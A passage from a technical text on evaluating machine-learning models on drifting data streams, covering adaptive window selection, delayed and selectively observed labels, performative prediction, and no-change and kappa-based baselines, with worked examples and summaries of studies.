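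max |R_j − R_t| + σ√( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 2 ln(2/δ) / (3n)

where the maximum is over the steps in the window. As with the choice of training data, a longer window trades less sampling error for more drift.

Suppose one example arrives per step and the risk changes by at most Δ per step. The drift term is at most (k − 1)Δ, and the sampling term is roughly 1/√k, ignoring constants and logarithms. They are about equal when kΔ = 1/√k, which gives a window of k = Δ^(−2/3) steps and an error of order Δ^(1/3). No method can achieve a better order under this assumption alone. The frozen model's risk changes by 0.0008 per step, so the formulas give a window of about 116 steps and an error of about nine percentage points.

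The example is fully specified, so we can also calculate the constants. The table shows estimates of the frozen model's accuracy at step 200, when the true accuracy is 74%. The last column combines the lag and the sampling error into a root-mean-square error.

| Window (steps) | Expected estimate | Lag (points) | Standard deviation from sampling (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
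| 20 | 74.8% | 0.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 76.0% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 85 | 77.4% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 116 | 78.6% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 200 (full average) | 82.0% | 8.0 | 2.7 | 8.4 |

The last 20 steps give the right answer on average, but an estimate from 20 losses is so noisy that it is typically further off than the full average. The best window is about 85 steps, with a typical error of 5.6 points. A window of 116 steps is almost as good, so the rough formula is useful even though it overstates the error.

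More labels reduce the error less on a changing stream than on a stable one. With 100 examples per step, the risk changes by 0.000008 from one example to the next, and the formulas give a window of 2,500 examples, or 25 steps, and an error of about two points. A hundred times as much data has reduced the error by a factor of 4.6, compared with a factor of ten on a stable stream.

The best window also differs between models on the same stream. The learner that trails the threshold by 0.01 has a constant error of 10.8%, so its old losses are as informative as its new ones. Averaging all 200 steps gives an error estimate with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 3.4 for a window of 85. Using one window for both models will make either the learner's score noisier than necessary or the frozen model's score outdated.

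### Choosing the window from the data

Nobody knows Δ on a real stream, but Han and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses a window without it. For each possible window it does the following:

1. Calculate the average loss.
2. Calculate a sampling margin from the number of losses and how much they vary.
3. Compare the average with that of every shorter window. Subtract both sampling margins from the difference, and count whatever is left as evidence of drift. If nothing is left, the evidence is zero.
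4. Add the largest evidence of drift to the window's own sampling margin.

The algorithm then uses the window with the smallest total. Suppose the error was 30% over the last 100 examples, 26% over the last 1,000 and 18% over the last 10,000. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the sampling margins are about 11.2, 3.4 and 0.9 points. The averages for 100 and 1,000 differ by 4 points, which is well within their combined margins, so there is no evidence of drift between them. The averages for 1,000 and 10,000 differ by 8 points. Subtracting their margins of 3.4 and 0.9 leaves 3.7 points of drift, and adding the longest window's own margin of 0.9 brings its total to 4.6. The three totals are 11.2, 3.4 and 4.6, so the algorithm uses the last 1,000 examples and reports an error of 26%.

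The algorithm's error is provably no larger than the bound for the best window, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. If the distribution changed K periods ago and has been stable since, the algorithm does about as well as someone who knew K. Under bounded drift, it achieves the Δ^(1/3) rate without needing Δ as an input.

Their experiments on real data test whether the method picks good models, a related but different task from estimating one model's error. They compared the method with fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. One data set contains 118,883 machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv over 200 weeks. The models estimated each week's share of papers on deep learning, which changed slowly. The other contains 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, with more abrupt changes. For these, the models predicted the logarithm of the price. Lower numbers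 are better in both rows.

| Data set | Adaptive | 1 period | 4 periods | 16 periods | 64 periods | 256 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper topics (excess error × 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Dubai apartments (squared error) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method was not the best on either data set, but it avoided large losses. The best fixed window for the paper topics, 64 weeks, was one of the two worst for the apartments. The best one for the apartments, four months, had an error on the paper topics more than twice that of the best window. A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive method on both, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The experiments set one of the algorithm's constants to zero, which makes the sampling margins smaller than those in the proof.

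*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) fits its forecasts to the longest recent window that shows no significant change from any shorter one. The reasoning is that a longer window gives a more stable fit, which is preferable unless it is significantly worse.

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses no explicit window. Its method uses wavelets, which describe a series by its overall average and a set of differences between neighbouring stretches of various lengths. The method sets a difference to zero if it is small enough to be noise, shrinks the others, and reconstructs the latest value. If a model's error was 10% in the first half of the record and 30% in the second, the overall average is 20% and the difference between the halves adds 10 points to the latest value. The estimate is 20% if the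 record is so short that the difference could be noise, and it moves towards 30% with more data.

With the simplest wavelets, the method has much the same guarantee as earlier adaptive windows. More complex wavelets can represent a trend in a few numbers. This suits cases like the frozen model, whose error rises in a straight line, because a window average always lags behind a trend. Baby and colleagues report that these wavelets estimated the latest value better than earlier methods in numerical tests, but they have no general proof that every type of wavelet does at least as well as the simplest.

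### When recent data are not the most relevant

All these methods treat recent losses as more relevant than old ones, which can be wrong when drift recurs. At the clinic that predicts flu, last January's losses may be a better guide to this January than last autumn's. Han and colleagues leave seasonal patterns and trends to future work.

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studied the same trade-off for the rolling origin, where the evaluator must decide how much weight to give each test period when choosing a model. Giving all the weight to the latest of K periods reduces the drift part of the error bound but multiplies the noise part by √K. The paper compares equal weights, weights that shrink with age at a fixed rate, and the latest period alone.

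In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed only once, from sex to education in 1983. Equal weights were slow to reflect the change. Using only the latest period was the worst choice when samples were small and the best when they were large. In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. There, using only the latest period meant following changes that soon reversed, and equal weights were best once each month had at least 250 flights. The gradually shrinking weights were never the worst of the three in either data set. Baranovski concludes that when drift recurs, the right weights depend on the path the distribution follows, which the evaluator has to know or estimate.

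## When labels arrive late, or depend on the prediction

In the basic test-then-train loop, each true label arrives before the next prediction, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The time between a prediction and when its label arrives is called the label delay, or verification latency. A window of recent losses can include only predictions whose labels have arrived.

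In the moving-threshold example, the learner uses the threshold from ten steps ago. If every label arrives 100 steps late, it uses the threshold from 110 steps ago, which is 0.11 behind the current one, and its accuracy falls from 89.2% to 81.2%. Replaying the recorded stream through the basic loop, which gives the learner each label immediately, would still produce an accuracy of 89.2%.

The delay also makes the score outdated. At step 200 the frozen model is 74% accurate, but the newest label is for step 100, when the model was 82% accurate. Averaging over the last 85 labels, the best window length when labels arrive immediately, gives a score of 85.4%.

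### A queue of pending predictions

The corrected loop keeps a queue of predictions that are waiting for their labels. At each step, the evaluator does the following:

1. Collect the labels that have just arrived, and compare each one with the stored prediction for that example. Record the loss under the date of the prediction.
2. Train on the newly labelled examples and remove them from the queue.
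3. Receive the new input, predict its label with the current model, and put the input, the prediction and the time in the queue.

The evaluator has to store each prediction until its label arrives, because recomputing the prediction then would use a model that has since trained on other labels.

In this version of the five-step example, the learner still predicts the most common label so far, or 0 if it has no data, but each label arrives two steps after its prediction, just before the learner makes the prediction at that step.

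| Step | Labels that have arrived | Prediction | True label | Loss | Errors the evaluator can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | none yet |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

The learner makes three errors instead of two because it starts learning later. At step 5, the evaluator can only report an error rate of 100%. The true rate of 60% is not known until step 7.

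The martingale bound still holds for this loop, because the model at step t depends only on labels that arrived earlier. An average over n consecutive predictions therefore has the usual margin of error once all n labels have arrived. An average taken earlier covers only the examples whose labels came quickly, which may differ from the rest.

Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, ran a weekly version of this loop on records from a South African university's online course site. Their models predicted whether a student who was active in a course this week would do nothing in it next week, so each outcome became known seven days after the prediction. They updated the models only with outcomes already known. They also kept each model fixed for all predictions issued at the same moment, so that the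 order in which students were processed could not affect the results. They chose alert thresholds using only the 31,633 of 32,815 outcomes that were known by the end of the period reserved for that purpose.

On 49,329 later predictions, the three models had an average precision between 0.665 and 0.679, compared with 0.377 for guessing. In the week of 2 April 2018, average precision fell to between 0.36 and 0.41. A university running the system live would have learned of the drop a week later. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl did not also run the basic loop, so the study does not measure how much immediate labels would have inflated the scores.

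### Following a prediction until the label arrives

While an example waits for its label, the model keeps learning from other labels and might now give a better answer. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for measuring this, called continuous re-evaluation, which Grzenda and two co-authors introduced in 2020. The model makes an initial prediction when the example arrives, periodic predictions while it waits, and a final prediction just before training on its label. The evaluator scores each kind separately to see whether, and how fast, the model corrects its early mistakes. The protocol assumes that every label arrives eventually.

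Scoring repeated predictions for the same case suits problems where a late correction is still useful, such as deciding whether a newly released app is malware. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) consider this infeasible for fraud detection and online credit scoring, where nobody can keep querying the model about the same case, so they score only the first prediction.

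Scoring the final prediction can completely hide the accuracy lost to the delay. On the moving threshold with a delay of 100 steps, the learner has trained on the labels of all earlier examples by the time it makes the final prediction. The basic loop would have used the same model, so the final predictions are 89.2% accurate. The initial predictions are only 81.2% accurate, and that is the accuracy for anyone who acts on a prediction when it is issued.

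Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, found the same pattern when they tested 15 learners on six artificial streams. Each stream had 100,000 examples and changed once, halfway through. Nine of the learners used oversampling, which gives the learner extra copies or artificial examples of a rare class. The score was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls, where a class's recall is the share of its cases that the model identifies. As the delay grew from 2,500 to 20,000 examples, the G-mean of the initial predictions fell. The G-mean of the last predictions before the labels arrived barely changed. At the longest delay, the oversampling learners' last predictions had a G-mean 0.10 to 0.14 higher than their initial predictions.

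The effect of delay varied much more on six real streams, where Awad and Sengar set the delay to between 0.1% and 1% of the stream's length. On forest-cover data, several learners lost more than half of their initial G-mean. Delay made almost no difference on credit-card fraud and credit-application data, where a drift detector found at most one change, or on a stream of insect recordings with 74 detected changes. Awad and Sengar conclude that the number of changes matters less than how far each one moves the boundary between the classes.

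On the electricity price stream, accuracy dropped sharply when labels arrived only 45 half-hours late, and longer delays reduced it only slightly more. Prices close together in time are similar, so much of a learner's accuracy on this stream comes from having the latest label.

Later predictions recovered up to 0.25 of G-mean on the forest data and almost nothing on the stable streams. Awad and Sengar then tested whether oversampling increased this recovery. They detected an increase for one of nine pairs of learners, the one built on naive Bayes, even though they favoured oversampling by counting only the cases in which the oversampler had improved. The best oversampler on the artificial streams was among the recommended choices on only one real stream, so a ranking from an artificial stream may not hold under different drift and delay.

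### When one class's labels arrive first

Amekoe and colleagues studied about 6.5 million account numbers that a bank's customers had added as transfer recipients. The model estimated the probability that fraudsters would use each account within 30 days. The bank identified most fraudulent accounts within a few days. After 30 days, it labelled every account it had not identified as fraudulent as genuine. Fewer than one in a thousand of all the accounts were fraudulent.

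An evaluator who scores predictions as their labels arrive would get misleading results. Suppose customers add 10,000 accounts on one day, and ten of them are fraudulent. A week later, the bank may have identified eight frauds and have no label for any genuine account. A model that flags every account would then have a perfect score. Amekoe and colleagues avoid this by grouping predictions by the month in which the model made them and scoring each month only once its labels have arrived.

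Gradient-boosted trees that waited for a full set of labels did better in all eight test months than a forest that trained on each label as it arrived, so quick access to the first frauds did not help learning either. The number of frauds in the training data mattered more. Training on three months of labels instead of one raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine accounts, by 22%.

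Delayed labels also make it harder to score a rare class, because recall is undefined when a window contains no labelled case of that class. If the class makes up 5% of a stream, a window of 60 examples contains no case of it 4.6% of the time. With a delay of 25 steps, only 35 of the 60 examples have labels, and the figure rises to 16.6%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, by Ronaldo Prati and Elaine Ribeiro de Faria, gives these calculations and recommends lengthening the window by the delay. The problem is worse when rare cases cluster. In real credit-card data, 38% of windows of 1,000 transactions contained no fraud, compared with 18% if frauds had arrived independently. Software that records undefined recall as 0 will falsely show recall collapsing in such windows.

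Late labels also weaken drift detectors that monitor errors. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, study systems that ask an expert to label selected examples, and note that a label may already be wrong when it arrives. With few or late labels, the detector ADWIN either missed the change or detected it only after the model had recovered. On a stream of 4,000 examples, ADWIN worked well only when the expert labelled more than a quarter of them and each label arrived in fewer than 200 steps.

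Castellani and colleagues switched to a detector that monitors only the inputs and needs no labels. It promptly detected the changes, which the researchers had created by corrupting the most informative input features. In the moving-threshold stream, however, the inputs always follow the same distribution, so such a detector would have no change to detect.

### Labels that depend on the model's decisions

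Prati and de Faria distinguish delay from selection. If neither the delay nor the choice of which examples get a label depends on the model or the label, the score's only problem is that it comes late. They simulated an average delay of 25 steps and used a fading average with a memory of about 100 steps. Recall computed from the labels that had arrived was, on average, within 1 point of the true recall. They also cite Parreira and Prati (2026), who found on eleven data sets and at seven levels of delay that measured performance falls as the delay grows. A learner trained on older labels performs worse, so a correct score should fall too.

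If the delay depends on the label, the cases labelled so far include too many from the class whose labels arrive sooner. Prati and de Faria illustrate this with a simulation in which positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative cases took 5. Recall was 86% on the confirmed cases and 71% on all cases. That gap is probably chance, because recall involves only positive cases, the simulated classifier was built to have 81% recall, and this was a single run. In 200 runs on another simulated stream with the same kind of delay, recall was off by 0.3 points on average. This kind of delay affects accuracy and precision more, because they depend on the mix of classes among the labelled cases.

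Errors are much larger when the model's own decisions determine which labels are observed. A lender that rejects everyone its model flags never learns which of them would have repaid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the model flags 200 applicants, including 60 of those 100. The lender could run a random audit by lending to a random 10% of the flagged applicants. On average, 6 of these 20 would default.

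| Applicants in the score | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if the lender could know every outcome | 60% | 82% |
| The 800 approved | 0% | 95% |
| The 800 approved and the 20 audited | 13% | 93% |
| The same, counting each audited applicant ten times | 60% | 82% |

Without audits, the lender observes only the defaults the model missed, so measured recall is 0% for any model. More data will not help, because the missing labels all belong to flagged applicants. Adding the audited loans without weights helps little, because these 20 applicants represent 200.

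The last row uses inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each audited case by one over its probability of being audited. This gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy. The number of defaults among 20 audited loans typically varies between 4 and 8, so the estimated recall ranges from 50% to 67%. The audits also cost money, because about 6 of the 20 borrowers will default.

### Filling the gaps with calibrated probabilities

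Prati and de Faria propose a less noisy estimate that uses the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Convert the model's score for each new case into a calibrated probability, meaning that of the cases given a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out positive. Labels that have already arrived are used to fit the conversion.
2. Count the case in fractions. A flagged applicant with a 30% probability of default adds 0.3 to the correctly flagged cases and 0.7 to the wrongly flagged ones.
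3. When the label arrives, subtract these fractions and add the true outcome. The evaluator must have stored the original fractions, because the conversion may have changed since.
4. If the label never arrives, leave the fractions in place and let them fade with age like any other old result.

If the model outputs probabilities instead of decisions, the evaluator multiplies them by the estimated label probabilities, which keeps the total for each class correct.

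In the loan example, 180 flagged applicants have no label. If their calibrated probabilities average 30%, they count as 54 defaults. Adding the 6 audited defaults makes 60, which gives an estimated recall of 60%. If the model is overconfident and the probabilities average 60%, they count as 108 defaults, and the estimated recall rises to 74%. The error in the recall estimate therefore depends on the calibration error. Prati and de Faria confirmed this in simulations with eight versions of the probabilities, where calibration error explained 99% of the variation in average bias.

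This method also needs random audits, because the probabilities for flagged applicants can be checked only on audited cases. It assumes that, among cases with the same model score, whether a label arrives does not depend on the label. If labels usually arrive after their examples have left the averaging window, the performance estimate is computed mostly from the model's own probabilities.

In simulations of a lender that audited 10% of flagged cases, recall computed from the available labels was 43 points too low. The interim estimate was 1.3 points too high on average and varied by about 2.5 points from run to run. The estimate from weighting the audits was 3 points too low and varied by 14 points. The interim estimate benefited from simulated probabilities that were close to the true ones, but a version that learned its calibration from arriving labels was only 1.8 points too low.

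The correction removed only part of the error when the delay depended on the label. With the audits still in place, estimated recall was 9.4 points too high. When every label eventually arrived, the plain score was nearly right and the correction made it 5.5 points too high.

Prati and de Faria then used two real data sets, one of 284,807 credit-card transactions and one of 148,517 network connections, some of them attacks. They simulated the delays and the audits so they could compare each estimate with the result from complete labels. The table gives the average error in recall over 15 runs, in percentage points.

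| Data and average delay | Available labels only | Weighted audits | Interim estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | −42.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud, 300 steps | −41.6 | −0.4 | −14.0 |
| Card fraud, 900 steps for frauds and 100 for others | −42.2 | −0.3 | −13.7 |
| Network attacks, no delay | −23.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, 300 steps | −24.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, 900 steps for attacks and 100 for others | −26.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

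The interim estimate was accurate for recall on the network data at every delay, but on the fraud data only when there was no delay. Even on the network data, it was about 9 points too low for precision and 7 points too low for specificity, the share of negative cases that the model correctly leaves unflagged. In one run, the calibrated probabilities of attack for unlabelled flagged connections averaged 86%, while 96% of those connections were attacks.

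Weighted audits did better throughout this table. They used the exact audit probabilities, which were known because the audits were simulated, but a lender that chooses its audits at random also knows these probabilities. The table averages over the whole stream, which suits weighting. When Prati and de Faria instead used a fading average with α = 0.999 on the fraud data, the average covered the equivalent of fewer than two frauds. The weighted recall was 29 points too low on average and varied by 41 points between runs.

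Without the calibration step, the estimate can be badly wrong. When the fraud model's raw scores were used in place of the missing labels, the estimated F1 was 0.95, while the true value was 0.01. The model had flagged every transaction with a missing label, so its raw scores agreed with its decisions, and the estimate counted almost all of those decisions as correct.

### Monitoring recall and specificity

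An overall error rate can change just because one class becomes more common. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall and specificity separately. Each estimate updates only when a label of its class arrives, so recall is estimated from a fixed number of positive cases, however rare they are. The detector compares both estimates with reference values from an initial period and raises an alarm when the combined difference exceeds a limit. Prati and de Faria set this limit by simulation so that a stable stream would cause a false alarm in 5% of runs.

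Changes in class frequency caused no extra false alarms for this detector, but they raised the false-alarm rate of the error-rate detector DDM by up to 70 percentage points when the classifier was better on one class than on the other. The new detector found a 20-point drop in specificity in 86% of simulated runs and a 20-point drop in recall in 53%. Detecting a drop in recall requires positive cases, and the detector found it in 19% of runs when about 25 positive cases followed the change and in 85% when about 250 did.

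These tests used complete and immediate labels. Late or missing labels would leave the detector with fewer positive cases, and selective labels would bias the recall it monitors. The detector also depends on the examples being independent. When Prati and de Faria replayed electricity and airline data in their original order, it raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs even though they had added no change. This happened partly because errors close in time resemble each other and partly because the data really drifted, and the test could not separate the two causes.

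### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and its predictions can also change the outcomes it does observe. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, in a paper of that name. In their framework, using a model f produces a data distribution P(f), and f is judged by its expected loss on examples from P(f). Replacing the model can therefore cause the distribution to drift.

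If a team retrains on the data that its last model produced, the new model will change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on one model if the distribution responds weakly enough to a change of model and the loss function is well behaved. That model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the different data it would produce. A later paper by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, lets the distribution depend on its own previous state as well as on the current model, so that a population can react gradually.

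A live test-then-train run includes all these effects. The martingale bound still applies, so the average loss estimates the average risk of the models in use, under the conditions those models' predictions created. Replaying a recorded stream gives every learner the same outcomes, so it assumes that predictions do not affect them.

A live run can still make the worse of two models look better. Suppose 40 of 100 students will become inactive next week unless a tutor contacts them, and contact keeps 60% of these students active. Model A flags exactly those 40, and model B flags nobody.

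| Evaluation | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a record in which tutors contacted nobody | 100% | 60% |
| Live run in which tutors contact the students A flags | 76% | 84% |

In the live run, 24 of the students A flagged stay active because of the tutors, and each counts as an error for A and a success for B. Both live scores are correct for the conditions under which they were measured, but using B alone would leave 40 students inactive instead of 16. The university should therefore compare the models by how many students become inactive under each, not by accuracy.

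The study of the South African university analysed old records, so nobody acted on the models' alerts. Its scores estimate how well the models would do if nobody acted on future alerts either. At a threshold of 0.30, the models would have flagged about half of all predictions, and contacting that many students could change the outcomes considerably.

### When a replay is still sound

A replay is sound if the predictions affect neither the outcomes nor which labels arrive. Weather forecasts have no effect on the rain, and one small trader's forecast hardly moves the price of electricity. A replay also works if the new model would lead to practically the same decisions as the system that produced the record. In both cases, the record must include when each label arrived, so that the replay can withhold it until then.

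If predictions affect outcomes, an ordinary record may not contain enough information to measure the effect. A model normally gives the same prediction for the same input, so it is hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the input. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that adding randomness to the predictions is one way to make the effect identifiable.

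Random exploration does the same with decisions. Suppose tutors had tossed a coin for each of the 100 students to decide whom to contact. The record of those decisions can be used to correctly estimate, on average, the results of following either model, even though the tutors followed neither. To evaluate model A, we keep only the students whose coin toss matched A's recommendation. On average, these are 20 contacted students from the at-risk group, 8 of whom become inactive, and 30 uncontacted students, who all stay active. The coin matches the recommendation half of the time, so each kept student counts twice, which gives an estimate of 16 inactive students. Model B recommends contacting nobody, so we keep the 50 uncontacted students, 20 of whom become inactive, which gives an estimate of 40.

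While the coin toss is in use, about 20 at-risk students go without help. Following model A but leaving a random 10% of the flagged students uncontacted would withhold help from fewer students. The uncontacted students' outcomes show how often the flags are right when nobody intervenes, although 10% of 40 flagged students is only 4 cases.

The method needs much more data when decisions have lasting effects. If contacting a student in week 3 affects what happens in week 8, the evaluator has to match whole sequences of decisions. If a coin toss decides each week whether to contact the student, only one ten-week sequence in 1,024 matches a given policy on average.

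## Reading and comparing test-then-train scores

A high test-then-train score is sometimes weak evidence that a learner has learned anything from its inputs, even when every label arrives immediately and no prediction changes an outcome. The martingale bound guarantees that the score is close to the learner's average risk, but a predictor that ignores the inputs may have the same risk. Evaluators therefore have to compare the score with the scores of such predictors. To choose between two learners, they also need a statistical test that works on a long stream of dependent examples.

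### The no-change baseline

In the Electricity data, the price often stays above or below its 24-hour average for hours, so neighbouring labels tend to match. Žliobaitė (2013) showed in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* that the no-change baseline, which repeats the last label seen, is 85.3% accurate on this data. About 58% of the labels are "down", so if labels were independent, two in a row would match only about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

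Žliobaitė compared the baseline with learners from the MOA software. The last column of the table shows the kappa-temporal statistic, explained below.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Kappa-temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging (many trees) | 88.6% | 22% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding option tree | 86.7% | 10% |
| No-change baseline | 85.3% | 0% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 83.6% | −12% |
| Single model with the drift detector DDM | 82.7% | −18% |
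| Naive Bayes | 74.2% | −76% |
| Always the most common class | 57.5% | −189% |

Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, then collected 18 published accuracies of new learners on this data set, including some of their own. Only six were higher than the baseline's, and one of those was measured on a subset of the data.

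When consecutive labels in a stream tend to match, many learners score well because they forget quickly. In an invented stream with two equally common classes, each label repeats the previous one 85% of the time and the inputs are pure noise. Always predicting the same class gives 50% accuracy, predicting the majority of the last three labels gives 76%, and repeating the last label gives 85%. A shorter memory raises the score even though the stream never drifts. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) distinguishes drift, where examples are not identically distributed, from temporal dependence, where they are not independent. Temporal dependence can occur under a fixed distribution.

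This makes accuracy a poor way to judge drift detectors. Žliobaitė tested a predictor that looks only at labels, predicts the most common one since its last reset, and resets at random moments. With no resets, it was 58% accurate on the Electricity data. Although the random resets did not indicate drift, accuracy rose with their frequency and reached 85% when the predictor reset after every example.

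Žliobaitė and colleagues repeated the test with a naive Bayes learner on three versions of the Electricity and forest-cover data: the original, one that kept the order of the labels but shuffled the inputs among examples with the same label, and one that was fully shuffled. The second version should remove most of the drift but keep the runs of similar labels. Random resets raised accuracy on the first two versions, and at high frequencies they beat the real detector, DDM. They lowered accuracy on the fully shuffled data because each reset threw away useful training examples. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) likewise found that blind adaptation, which resets the learner without looking for a change, had the highest or second-highest accuracy on real streams, and attributed this to temporal dependence.

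Several other standard streams have the same problem. In the forest-cover data, 95% of labels match the previous one, although the most common class makes up only 49% of the examples. In a version of the Poker data that comes with MOA, the no-change baseline is 75% accurate. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* attributes this to the order of the examples in the file, because the baseline is only 43% accurate on the original version, which is what it would get if the labels were independent.

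The 85% score is still correct if each label arrives before the next prediction. When labels arrive late, the fair baseline repeats the latest label received. On the invented stream, a label from ten steps ago matches the current one only 51% of the time, so the baseline loses its advantage.

### Measuring the gain over the last label

Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed the kappa-temporal statistic to show how much a learner adds to the no-change baseline. If p is the learner's accuracy and p_last is the baseline's, then

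kappa-temporal = (p − p_last) / (1 − p_last)

A perfect learner scores 100% and one that matches the baseline scores 0%. A learner worse than the baseline scores below 0%, with no lower limit. On the Electricity data, the baseline has an error rate of 14.7%. Leveraging bagging lowers that by 3.3 percentage points, so it scores 22%.

Kappa-temporal becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. On a stream of network connections, where attacks come in long bursts, Žliobaitė and colleagues report a baseline accuracy of 99.9%. A learner with 99.8% accuracy would have a kappa-temporal of −100%, though it would make only one more error per thousand predictions.

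They also tried giving learners the information that the baseline uses. One method adds the last few labels to the inputs. Another multiplies the learner's probability for each class by the ratio of the class's probability after the last label to its general probability. On the invented stream, "up" has a general probability of 50%, and 85% after another "up". If the last label was "up" and the learner gives "up" 40% and "down" 60%, the multipliers are 1.7 and 0.3, and after rescaling "up" has a probability of 79%. The second method assumes that the inputs depend only on the current label.

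Both methods made ordinary learners much more accurate on the Electricity and forest-cover data, but most of the improved learners were only about as accurate as the no-change baseline or slightly better. Almost all the useful information in the past labels came from the last one or two.

### When one class is more common

Accuracy can also be high because one class is common. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares a classifier with a chance predictor that predicts each class as often as the classifier does but assigns its predictions at random. Bifet and colleagues show with the following 100 cases that kappa can hide a poor result.

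| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Actually negative | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The classifier gets 40 + 25 cases right, so its accuracy is 65%. A chance predictor that says "positive" 45% of the time is right on 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 48% of cases. Kappa is therefore

(0.65 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 32.7%

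But always predicting "positive" would be right 70% of the time. Bifet and colleagues put this majority-class accuracy in the formula in place of chance and call the result kappa-m:

(0.65 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = −16.7%

Here, a positive kappa does not mean that the classifier beats the majority-class predictor. Kappa compares the classifier with a chance predictor that predicts "positive" equally often, in 45% of cases. Because 70% of cases are positive, this chance predictor is much less accurate than the majority-class predictor.

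The classifier can still be useful despite its negative kappa-m, because kappa-m, like accuracy, treats all errors as equal. The classifier finds 25 of the 30 negative cases, while the majority-class predictor finds none. If a missed negative counts c times as much as a misclassified positive, the classifier's weighted error is 30 + 5c and the majority-class predictor's is 30c, so the classifier is better whenever c is above 1.2.

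When the most common class in a stream changes, even a majority-class predictor can have a high kappa. Suppose 80% of labels are "up" in the first half of a window and 80% are "down" in the second half. A predictor that follows the recent majority and switches at the right moment is 80% accurate. Over the whole window, both classes are equally common in the labels and in the predictions, so chance accuracy is 50% and kappa is 60%, although the predictor never used an input. Bifet and colleagues saw a milder version on the Electricity data, where a predictor that repeats the majority of the last 1,000 labels had a positive kappa in some periods. Kappa-m is measured against that same predictor, so the predictor's own kappa-m is always zero. For a while, a Hoeffding tree had a negative kappa-m even though its kappa was still positive.

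Kappa-temporal is kappa-m with a majority window of one label. An evaluator needs both scores because each one's baseline is weak where the other's is strong. In a set of daily weather records from the Houston area, only 3% of days had high ozone. A predictor that never forecasts high ozone is 97% accurate on these records and the no-change baseline is 95% accurate, so the predictor's kappa-temporal is about 40%.

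Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend a combined measure, the geometric mean of kappa and kappa-temporal, with negative values counted as zero. This measure can still mislead because it includes kappa. If the labels in the 100-case example were independent, the no-change baseline would be 58% accurate and the classifier's kappa-temporal would be 17%. The combined measure would be 23%, even though the majority-class predictor is more accurate than the classifier. It is safer to report the accuracy of both baselines next to the learner's.

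For this reason, *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) includes two baselines in a test-then-train comparison on 24 streams. It records kappa every 50 examples, over the latest 50. Kappa is noisy over such short windows, and it is undefined when a window contains only one class and the learner predicts only that class, because chance accuracy is then 100%.

### Testing further ahead

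Fast adaptation can raise a learner's score even when the learner beats the no-change baseline. In online continual learning, researchers train neural networks on long streams while trying to keep what the networks learned earlier. They often report online accuracy, a test-then-train score on small batches. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined this score in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, using two streams of dated photographs. One has 460,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks, and the other has 39 million pictures, each of which the network must assign to one of about 700 locations.

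A "blind" classifier that repeats the last label was 50% accurate on the landmarks, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. Predicting the most common of the last ten labels was 17% accurate on the locations. Neighbouring photographs probably share a label so often because people upload several pictures of one place together.

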